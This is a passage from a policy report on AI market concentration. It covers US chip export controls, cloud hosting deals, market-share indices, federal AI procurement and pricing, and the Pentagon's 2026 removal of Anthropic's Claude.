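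The rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could generally receive chips without a licence. China, Macau and countries under an American arms embargo remained almost entirely cut off. All other countries, including India, Brazil and Poland, formed a middle group, where buyers had four ways to obtain chips. BIS set the limits in "total processing performance", its measure of a chip's speed. The approximate chip numbers below are for H100s, which score about 15,800 each.

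| Route | Who could use it | Limit, in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any company from outside the embargoed group | 1,700 a year per buyer |
| Ordinary licence | Any company from outside the embargoed group | 50,000 per country up to the end of 2027, shared by all licensed buyers |
| National validated end user | Any company from outside the embargoed group | 40,000 per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
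| Universal validated end user | Companies with headquarters, and any parent company, in the United States or the 18 partners | A share of the company's own total |

Universal status was the most valuable. One approval would have let a company build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed group, provided it followed the security guidelines and gave BIS 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site. The company that owned the chips and any separate company that operated them would both have needed approval, through what BIS called an intensive application process.

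In return, the company had to keep most of its computing power at home or in partner countries:

- It could place no more than 25 percent outside the United States and the 18 partners.
- It could place no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group.
- An American company could place no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

These percentages applied to all the AI computing power that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. An American cloud provider with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them.

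The rule set no minimum size, so a small American or British cloud could apply. But universal status set limits as shares of a company's total chips, which favored companies that already owned many. A cloud with 20,000 chips could have placed only 1,400 of them in Brazil under universal status, fewer than the small-order exception allowed any buyer each year. A single Brazilian site with 10,000 chips would have required it to own about 143,000 in total. National status would have suited it better because the limits were the same for every company, but it would not have had the single worldwide approval that a larger rival could use.

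The rule was stricter for cloud providers from the middle group. An Indian provider could not obtain universal status at any size, and the limits on national status applied to it even in India. BIS set those limits to allow clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models would need. Foreign customers could still use the leading models over the internet, so an Indian bank could have rented the best American model even though an Indian company could not have trained an equally capable one at home on American chips.

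This is the most direct way a compute rule could reduce the number of leading providers. Few companies would have reached the limit, though, because 320,000 H100s cost $8 billion at an assumed $25,000 each. The rule also placed no controls on open-weight models, so companies in the middle group could still have downloaded and adapted them.

BIS planned to list approved companies in its export regulations. It never enforced the rule, so nobody knows which cloud providers it would have approved.

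### What replaced the Diffusion rule

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS promised to repeal and replace it and told its officials not to enforce it, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a note by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

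For the next 18 months the rule remained in the regulations but had no force. It had also moved an older licence requirement, covering companies based in China wherever they operated, to a different part of the regulations, so exporters asked whether that requirement still applied. BIS issued guidance confirming that it did, which Holland & Knight (2026) summarised in June. BIS had sent a successor rule to the White House for review that February, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026).

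Meanwhile, customer checks returned as part of export licensing. Under a January 2026 rule on chips for China and Macau, BIS requires the company receiving the chips to screen its customers rigorously to prevent prohibited users from using the chips remotely. The licence applicant must also list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule mainly targets renting. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip might still use one in a Malaysian data centre, and BIS (2026) says it aims to close this way around the restrictions on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters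 or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence. Owners and operators of data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across data centres that work as a linked whole. That is about 760 H100s, which would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and colleagues had in mind clusters of tens of thousands of chips. The new rule covers much smaller clouds than their proposal would have, so their reason for expecting little harm to competition doesn't apply. The operator of a data centre with 1,000 H100s must now investigate who ultimately owns its customers.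 A data centre with 500 could exceed the threshold only as part of a linked group.

The second part of the rule explicitly favours American companies. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for smuggling or diversion. Sales to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them, so a Malaysian cloud provider must wait for a licence that an American competitor in Malaysia does not need.

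Universal status and this exemption both depend on nationality, but they treat small American clouds differently. The exemption requires no long application and doesn't limit the share of chips abroad, so it is as useful to an American company with 5,000 chips as to one with a million. It disadvantages local clouds in the five countries and clouds from third countries that want to build there. It's less clear what will happen to an older programme for trusted data centres, which BIS created in October 2024 and the Diffusion rule then split into national and universal status.

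The public also cannot see who benefits, because the exemption covers a whole class of companies without a list of those approved, and American law generally keeps individual export licence applications confidential.

### From favoured clouds to fewer models

Suppose a Malaysian bank must keep its customers' data in the country, so it needs a model that runs in a Malaysian data centre. If American clouds can get chips there sooner than anyone else, the bank will choose from whatever models those clouds sell. The export rule affects who builds the data centre, but the cloud's business deals determine how many models the bank can choose from, and three kinds of deal could reduce that number.

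Exclusive hosting is the simplest arrangement. If a developer promises to sell its models through only one cloud, customers of other clouds can't get them, or at least can't get them as conveniently. Preferred hosting is milder. For example, the developer's newest model might reach one cloud a few months before the rest.

Investment can have a similar effect. A cloud provider that owns part of a developer profits when customers choose that developer's model, so it has a reason to list that model first. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining such partnerships when Heim and colleagues wrote. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that some developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud. But the money also pays for training runs that few other backers could afford. Without investment from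 Amazon and Google, Anthropic might not have become a serious rival to OpenAI.

The third kind is credits, which clouds give to young companies as free or discounted computing. A start-up might have $100,000 in credits from one cloud, where running a model would use up all of them, while an equally good model elsewhere would cost $70,000. The start-up will probably choose the first model, even though it is more expensive to run, because the credits cover it. By the time they run out, the start-up may have built its product around that model, and the cost of leaving, including any exit fees, can keep it there.

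The main counterargument is that cloud marketplaces can widen the choice of models. Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry each sell models from several developers under one contract and one bill. A bank that has already approved a cloud as a supplier can try a second model there without months of new legal and security checks. A small developer can reach thousands of customers without building a data centre in each country. If customers can spend their credits on any model in the marketplace, the credits tie them to the cloud but not to a particular model. Under these conditions, a few privileged clouds could give a Malaysian bank more choice than a dozen local ones with one model each.

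Exclusive deals have also been weakening. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier until January 2025, and that November OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. By the end of the year, Anthropic's models were on sale through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The largest developers need more computing than one cloud can easily supply, and clouds lose customers if they lack a popular model. Both pressures discourage exclusive deals, regardless of export rules. Developers with less bargaining power may still have to accept a cloud's terms.

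A marketplace helps with only some of the risks. All its models may stop at once if the cloud itself fails, and a government customer can use only the models with the right security authorization. Offering many models also doesn't ensure that customers use many. If a marketplace offers 50 models but nine-tenths of requests go to one, a fault in that model affects most requests.

Marketplace operators bill customers for each model they use, so they have the figures to settle whether fewer providers really means fewer models in use. Heim and colleagues' proposal covers the rental of raw computing power and leaves out services that sell ready-made models. Extending the record-keeping duty to the largest marketplaces, and requiring them to report only each model's total share of use, would give regulators evidence on this question. It would also cost little, and the smallest clouds could be exempt.

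## How concentrated AI supply would be without these rules

AI supply would probably be concentrated even if no government had regulated compute. A leading model costs so much to train that few companies can try, and those with the most customers can bear the cost most easily. The rules may still have increased concentration, and comparing market figures from before and after they took effect gives a rough idea of how much.

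### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration as the sum of companies' squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. Since 2023, American competition authorities have treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, a report by a venture capital firm, has recent figures for paid model use. It estimates what businesses spend on models through an API, the connection that lets a company's own software send requests to a model. Anthropic has 55 percent of this spending, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent:

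55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The other 5 percent of the market adds at most 25. Two and a half companies of equal size would score about the same.

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its report draws on a September survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at US businesses, according to Yue (2026), in *Global Enterprise AI Spending Reaches $176.8 Billion*. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* put OpenAI first instead, with about 56 percent of spending, based on a survey of 100 executives at very large companies. Those executives expected OpenAI to take 53 percent in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18 percent each, according to The Decoder, which noted that a16z invests in OpenAI. Each firm's survey favours the company it has invested in, but a16z's forecast still gives a concentration index of about 3,460.

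The market looks less lopsided by other measures. Of 162 businesses that named their main platform for running AI agents, 33 percent named OpenAI, 24 percent Google and 11 percent Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Those three shares alone put the index at 1,770. Many businesses also use more than one provider. The payments company Ramp found that 16 percent of businesses in its data paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8 percent a year earlier (Kharazian, *Anthropic's breakout month*). Market shares don't capture this overlap, which gives those businesses some protection if one model fails.

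Computing is less concentrated than spending on models. Amazon had 26 percent of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Much of that spending is unrelated to AI.

For AI chips, Epoch AI combines chip makers' disclosures with analysts' estimates and counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. Its 71 percent figure is the combined share of the five largest owners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world total at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth. If Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle split the rest of the 71 percent evenly, the index is about 1,150. Any uneven split would make it higher.

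| Market | Largest shares | Index | Source of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips owned, end of 2025 | Google about 25%, Meta about 10% | At least 1,150 | Epoch AI |
| Cloud infrastructure spending, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 1,360 | Synergy, in Haranas |
| Business spending on model APIs, September 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 4,070 | Menlo Ventures |

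OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, yet together they take 86 percent of the API spending in Menlo's estimate. A developer can therefore lead the market without owning data centres if it can raise enough money to rent them.

### Why few companies build leading models

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek predicted much of this in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). They argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply it more cheaply than several could. They expected intense competition among less capable models.

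AI developers with more customers have a cost advantage because a developer pays for training once, however many customers it has. Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion developing equally good models, and one has 100 million customers while the other has 10 million. Development costs the first company $10 per customer and the second $100. The larger company can charge less or spend the difference on a better model. These fixed costs are very large in practice. According to Yue, Menlo estimates annual spending on model development at $102.5 billion and business spending on using AI at $176.8 billion.

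The cost of staying at the frontier is also rising quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so a newcomer would need over $70 billion to build the same capacity. Renting spreads the cost out, but a cloud company will want to know that the customer can pay for years.

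AI chips are scarce, and their rental prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Four or five customers account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, but other developers can still get chips for now. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic together using 15 to 20 percent. If those two quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their combined share will double in two and a half years.

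Competition authorities have focused on who controls these inputs. In April 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) identified more than 90 interconnected partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It warned that companies controlling chips, data or routes to customers could use them to hold back rivals.

The US Federal Trade Commission examined three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had gained rights to be consulted or to exercise some control, and could see sensitive technical and business information. They worried that the deals might make it harder for other developers to get computing and engineers. Such deals would appeal to both sides even without a compute threshold, because the developer needs chips and the cloud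 company wants a large customer.

### What pulls the other way

Any given level of AI ability soon becomes cheap. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a particular benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today would cost less than a cent in two years. The rate depends heavily on the test, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Even a 3-fold annual drop would let many companies offer last year's abilities.

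Customers may not want models with last year's abilities, though. In *The moat is moot*, Nicolas (2026) accepts that individual models become commodities but argues that the leading laboratories can still profit by staying ahead. Menlo's spending figures support this. Open-weight models rose from 11 to 19 percent of US business use in a year, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent. Yue attributes the difference to price, as open-weight models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70.

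An index based on spending therefore overstates how concentrated use is. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all charged the same price per token, the index for use would still be very high, at about 3,100 instead of 4,070.

Chinese companies receive 89 percent of what American businesses spend on open-weight models, according to Yue. Moonshot's Kimi models account for 61 percent, DeepSeek for 15 percent and Zhipu's GLM for 11 percent, while Meta's Llama, the most popular American choice, accounts for 7 percent. These shares give a concentration index of about 4,100, so the open-weight part of the market is as concentrated as the whole. The consequences differ, however, because many companies can host the same downloaded weights and can keep doing so if Moonshot goes bankrupt.

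Spending figures also miss companies that download a model and run it themselves. The US House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) spent seven months investigating such use at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Companies chose these models for their price, customizability and near-frontier performance.

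Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' findings that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on infrastructure in the United States, and that one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so neither would add to Alibaba's share of developers' revenue.

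The committees see the growing use of Chinese models as a security threat and have an interest in emphasizing how widespread it is. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* suggests the growth may be overrated, since it has not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Both accounts can be right if companies use Chinese models for cheap, routine work and keep an American one for harder tasks.

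Open-weight models may also become less freely available. The committees say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Businesses could keep the weights they had already downloaded, but those would gradually fall behind newer models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap between the best open-weight and closed models at four months in June, slightly wider than in the previous October.

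### Concentration before the thresholds

The cloud market was already about as concentrated as it is now before governments set any compute threshold. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 61 percent of cloud spending in the third quarter of 2023, 62 percent a year later and 63 percent in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). In 2026 their share was back at 61 percent. It barely changed over three years of new AI rules, although newer clouds such as CoreWeave grew quickly.

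Model use has changed much more. Menlo's earlier surveys, quoted by Willison (2024) and in National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), make a rough history possible:

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Index, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 50% | 12% | – | 2,640 |
| Late 2024 | 34% | 24% | – | 1,730 |
| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 20% | 2,130 |
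| Late 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | 2,770 |
| September 2026 | 31% | 55% | 9% | 4,070 |

The first two index figures count only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the true values were higher. Menlo sometimes described its measure as use and sometimes as spending, and small differences between the rows mean little.

A compute threshold can't have caused OpenAI's half share of the market in 2023, because President Biden's reporting order was only two months old at the end of that year and no known model had reached its threshold. OpenAI's lead then shrank while the order was in force.

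The later rows are harder for defenders of the rules to explain, because the index rose by about 1,300 in the year to September 2026, soon after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and while California's law was taking effect. But Google lost the most share, falling from 21 to 9 percent, and it can afford compliance better than almost any other company. Anthropic gained share while owing the same duties. Menlo's explanation, that businesses pay for the most capable models, especially for coding, fits this pattern better.

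### How much the rules could explain

If compliance costs drove out smaller companies, providers outside the top three should have lost market share. Their combined share of API spending fell from 12 to 5 percent over that year. If the rules caused the entire loss, small providers would hold those seven points without them. Taking the points from the three leaders in proportion to their size would lower the concentration index from about 4,070 to 3,490, so the rules would account for about a seventh of present concentration.

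The true figure is probably much closer to zero. The outsiders include open-weight developers, whose share of spending fell partly because they cut prices, and the official estimates of reporting costs are tiny compared with the cost of a large training run. The calculation leaves out any companies that never started because of the rules. Investors might know of some, but they can't be identified from market shares.

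Chip export controls have restricted Chinese developers since October 2022 and may have a larger effect than other compute rules. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. With more American chips, Moonshot or DeepSeek could train bigger models and serve more customers. If any compute rule has kept a serious competitor from the frontier, export controls are the most likely to have done so. Security worries would still limit how much of the American market a Chinese company could win.

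Models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP are subject to the EU's systemic-risk duties but fall below California's threshold. To measure the effect of the EU threshold, researchers could count how many models in that range developers sell in the United States but withhold from Europe, and do the same for models just under 10²⁵ FLOP. If developers withheld 3 of 20 models in the higher group and 1 of 20 in the lower one, the threshold might explain the difference of 10 percentage points, but with so few models, so might chance. Making the same comparison for the period before the duties took effect in August 2025 would help rule out other causes, such as larger models raising more privacy or copyright problems in Europe.

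## How government authorization and purchasing narrow the choice of models

A government can narrow the choice of AI models without regulating any developer, because it decides what its own staff may use. In the United States, a model usually reaches federal workers in four steps: a security authorization, a place on a purchasing schedule, a government-wide price agreement and an order from an agency. Unlike compute thresholds, these steps mostly don't exempt small developers.

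### From security review to an agency's order

The federal government reviews the security of cloud services through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP. Its three main levels, Low, Moderate and High, reflect how much harm a breach would do. Low involves about 150 security controls and High about 400. On the traditional route, a company had to find an agency to sponsor it, pay an outside assessor and keep reporting on its security for as long as it sold to the government. Industry estimates usually put the time at a year or more and the cost at several hundred thousand dollars to $2 million. OpenAI can easily afford that, but a start-up that expects $500,000 a year in federal sales probably won't apply.

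FedRAMP began changing the process in 2025 with a faster track called 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks and needs no sponsoring agency. That August it also gave priority to chatbots that federal employees would use routinely. By early 2026 Perplexity, Gemini for Government and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise had Low authorizations, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* (2026). A wait of about half a year is a big improvement, but well-known companies benefited first. The developer of a specialised model for reading scanned benefit claims, for instance, would not have qualified for priority. Higher levels still take time. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) described Claude Enterprise as still in process for Moderate, although a separate version, Claude for Government, already had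 High.

A company can avoid the wait by selling through a cloud that already has authorization. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds (FedScoop, *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*). A small developer can do the same if a large cloud provider agrees to host its model in the authorized part of the service. Agencies that buy through a cloud can then choose only from the models its provider hosts there.

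The next step is the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts with pre-agreed terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), the main buyer for civilian agencies, runs it. Few companies need to drop out at this step, because a reseller can list their products under its own contract. One reseller, Carahsoft, offers products from more than 300 companies this way. Selling directly is harder. GSA did not sign its first direct contract with a small business under its government-wide pricing programme until October 2026, about 18 months after the programme began (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

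Price agreements come third and are optional, but a company without one may have to compete with products that cost almost nothing. Finally, the agency places its order and grants an "authority to operate", a formal decision that it accepts the security risk. GSA's *Buy SI* (GSA now calls AI "super intelligence") advises agencies to reuse an authority that another agency has already granted. This avoids months of repeated checks, but it also gives the second agency a reason to buy what the first one bought, even if another model would suit its work better.

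### One dollar per agency

GSA started the pricing programme, OneGov, in April 2025 to negotiate once for the whole government. OpenAI signed the first AI agreement that August, at $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the price within days and extended the offer to Congress and the courts, and Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents.

| Provider | Promotional price per agency | Terms GSA listed in late November 2026 |
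|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 | $0.25 per agency until March 2027 |

An agency could have bought all five for $3.14. OneGov therefore made it easier for agencies to try several models from the companies on the list. Other companies had to compete with a price too low to ever recover the cost of a security review. Two House committees have proposed a ban on Chinese models in federal work, which would also rule out most of the popular open-weight alternatives.

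By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which gave about 3.4 million people access, a GSA official said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). That figure counts everyone with access, whether or not they use the tools. OpenAI counted just over a million users, including those in state and local government.

The three largest deals were due to end on 30 September 2026. OpenAI's replacement took effect the next day, Anthropic extended its old offer by a month, and Google's deal remains in force after several extensions. GSA (2026) announced the OpenAI terms on 10 September, so agencies had less than three weeks to plan for them. Under the new terms, agencies pay half the normal price for tokens, with no platform fee or minimum order, and state, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) adds that the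 agreement includes "most-favored" pricing protection and a review after one year, and requires OpenAI to give GSA data on use and savings. Anthropic's October agreement gives a 40 percent discount and also has no minimum.

The new prices are still a large increase for agencies that use the tools heavily. If an agency's 10,000 employees each used $10 of tokens a month at the normal price, its annual bill would be $600,000 with OpenAI's discount or $720,000 with Anthropic's, compared with $1 before. An analyst quoted in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) points out that bills are also hard to predict, because a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

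GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion and given roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI, which works out to about $400 in savings per employee. If GSA measured the savings against normal prices, the promotions postponed roughly that much cost per employee.

### Whether cheap entry costs the government its bargaining power

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, argued in a March 2026 paper that the dollar deals work like loss leaders, persuading agencies to adopt a product before they know what it will cost to keep. By renewal, staff have built their routines around the product, and the seller knows that leaving would be disruptive. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote. She points out that federal purchasing rules already warn against "buying-in", where a company bids below cost and expects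 to recover the money later.

Tillipman attributes agencies' dependence on a model mainly to habit rather than technology. An agency may be able to connect another model to its systems quickly, but its employees have saved projects, learned which requests work and stopped doing some tasks by hand. Tillipman said in a webinar that she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account. She proposes that companies commit to a price for after the promotion ends, and that agencies limit their pilots and track how dependent they are becoming.

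Some officials share the worry. Mike Horton, formerly the acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, told FedScoop that companies wanted him to build workflows around their products so that he would be stuck with them when the price rose. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, thought critics exaggerated the hidden costs, because an agency would have to pay for integration and maintenance even if it bought the licences at full price.

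GSA's reply is that buying separately has drawbacks too. Laura Stanton, who leads its purchasing arm, said at the same webinar that it produces duplicate contracts with different terms and weakens the government in negotiations. Before OneGov, agencies often paid different prices for identical software. The chief information officer at the Medicare and Medicaid agency asked whether anyone would rather have 50 agencies negotiate separately for similar services.

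Both arguments can be right because they concern different kinds of power. A single buyer can threaten to take a very large order elsewhere, but the threat is less believable if its staff refuse to give up the vendor's product.

The renewals suggest that Tillipman was too pessimistic about the immediate terms. A company certain that agencies couldn't leave would have had less reason to offer half price with no minimum. But the companies set the prices that the discounts apply to, and most-favored pricing would not stop them from raising prices for all customers. The number of agencies that switch models will be better evidence of whether habit keeps them on the same one, and OpenAI's usage reports to GSA should contain some of that evidence.

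The change to usage pricing may help competition. At an assumed $20 per person per month, giving 10,000 employees a second chatbot would cost $2.4 million a year even if nobody used it. When agencies pay by the token with no minimum, a second model costs almost nothing until someone uses it, though the agency still has to train staff and do the security work.

### The bid protests

Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells AI tools to agencies, tried to stop the first agreements. In August 2025 it filed protests with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints about federal contracts. It argued that the $1 price broke commercial pricing rules, risked lock-in and undermined competition, and that the products did not meet federal security requirements. Its chief executive said the dollar bought only the ordinary interface, so agencies would still pay regular fees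 for the secure models, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). Ask Sage later filed a third protest, against Google's agreement.

In December GAO dismissed the protests over OpenAI and Anthropic without deciding whether any of this was true. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) explains the OpenAI decision. GSA had introduced the $1 price by modifying Carahsoft's existing contract, and GAO generally doesn't review contract modifications. It makes an exception for changes that go beyond the original contract's scope, but only an actual or prospective bidder can invoke it. Ask Sage sold its own products through Carahsoft, so GAO treated it as a supplier with no right to protest.

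This is a serious gap for small companies, because selling through a reseller makes it easy for them to join the schedule but leaves them without standing to challenge what happens there. Carahsoft has little reason to protest a deal it is selling.

### USAi and the memorandum on lock-in

GSA also runs a platform that makes it easier to switch models. Its in-house chatbot, GSAi, gave employees a choice of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In August 2025 GSA launched USAi, a similar service for other agencies. Employees can use it to compare two models on the same task without starting a new purchase.

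USAi was free at first but now charges a platform fee plus the cost of the models used. An agency that buys ChatGPT directly pays no platform fee, so the service most useful for avoiding dependence on one company has become relatively less attractive. GSA also decides which models USAi offers. In February 2026 GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and the purchasing schedule, which affected every agency that relied on the platform for Claude. GSA restored the company only after a court order on 26 March.

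The other counterweight is M-25-22, a memorandum on buying AI that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It directs agencies to guard against lock-in through contract terms on data and model portability, knowledge transfer and price transparency. These requirements apply to new solicitations from about October 2025 and to later renewals, so they did not cover the first dollar deals, which were made about two months earlier.

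GSA says the 2026 OpenAI agreement supports the memorandum. Its announcement lists discounts, ways to order, training and data safeguards, but does not mention moving an agency's work to another provider. The contract may say more, and having no minimum order makes leaving cheaper. The wider evidence suggests that agencies have made limited use of the memorandum's protections. Nearly a year after the memorandum appeared, Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, still counted weak exit rights and unchecked dependence on vendors among the gaps in federal AI buying.

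A stricter policy would require a second supplier for important work. prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, cites the Pentagon's rule from the 1960s to the 1980s that at least two plants must be able to make critical military chips. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the military could substitute one plant's chips for the other's, while two AI models give different answers. An agency would have to test the second model regularly to be able to count on it in an emergency.

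### How the Pentagon removed Claude

Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model authorized in the Pentagon's classified systems. Under Secretary Emil Michael described a "whoa moment" when leaders realised how much they depended on one company (Fortune, 2026). A demanding authorization process had produced a small monoculture, even though several American companies were selling comparable models elsewhere.

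Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove it within 180 days.

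The designation affected contractors as well as the Pentagon. Contractors had to make a reasonable inquiry into whether they had used Claude in government work, report any use within three business days and submit a plan for dealing with it within ten, according to Mayer Brown (2026). They could request waivers for individual programmes.

Civilian agencies replaced Claude quickly. *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the Department of Health and Human Services directed its employees to ChatGPT and Gemini. The State Department switched its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose training data ended 13 months earlier than Claude's (Defense One, 2026). Employees who had built custom tools on Claude had until 6 March to move them. Quality fell, but these agencies had alternatives ready, which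 is some evidence that having several companies on the schedule works.

Replacing Claude was harder for the Pentagon. A source close to Palantir, whose defence software used Claude, told Scientific American that swapping the model itself was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). The surrounding work would take longer. Operators would have to change the data they fed into the system and check that the replacement performed as expected, according to *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, which put the delay at three months or longer. In Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026), some users warned that it could take up to 18 months, about three times as long as the removal order allowed.

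Habit also mattered. Air Force Times (2026) reported that some military users were delaying the switch away from Claude and others were preparing to return to it once the dispute ended. One contractor said IT staff hated the switch because they had finally persuaded operators to use AI. This is the kind of dependence Tillipman describes, although some users also thought Claude was the better model.

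The public record gives little idea of the total cost. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, but that figure is for the product itself and excludes the cost of replacing it. In October the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) still listed the difficulty and cost of switching models as a question for Congress.

Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains. The majority held that the law covers a company that might, even with good intentions, alter its product in ways that deny the government a function. Anthropic said it had no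 remote "kill switch", but the court replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

The Pentagon can therefore continue to exclude Claude, while civilian agencies can buy it at a 40 percent discount. In March, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to stop using Claude, but by October it had given Anthropic a contract without competitive bidding.

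The effect on the number of providers is mixed. By 1 May xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreements covering the Pentagon's classified systems, so the department now depends less on one company. But the court majority's reasoning could apply to other developers, since all of them change their models through training. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. A company that wants to restrict military use of its models may decide not to sell to the Pentagon.

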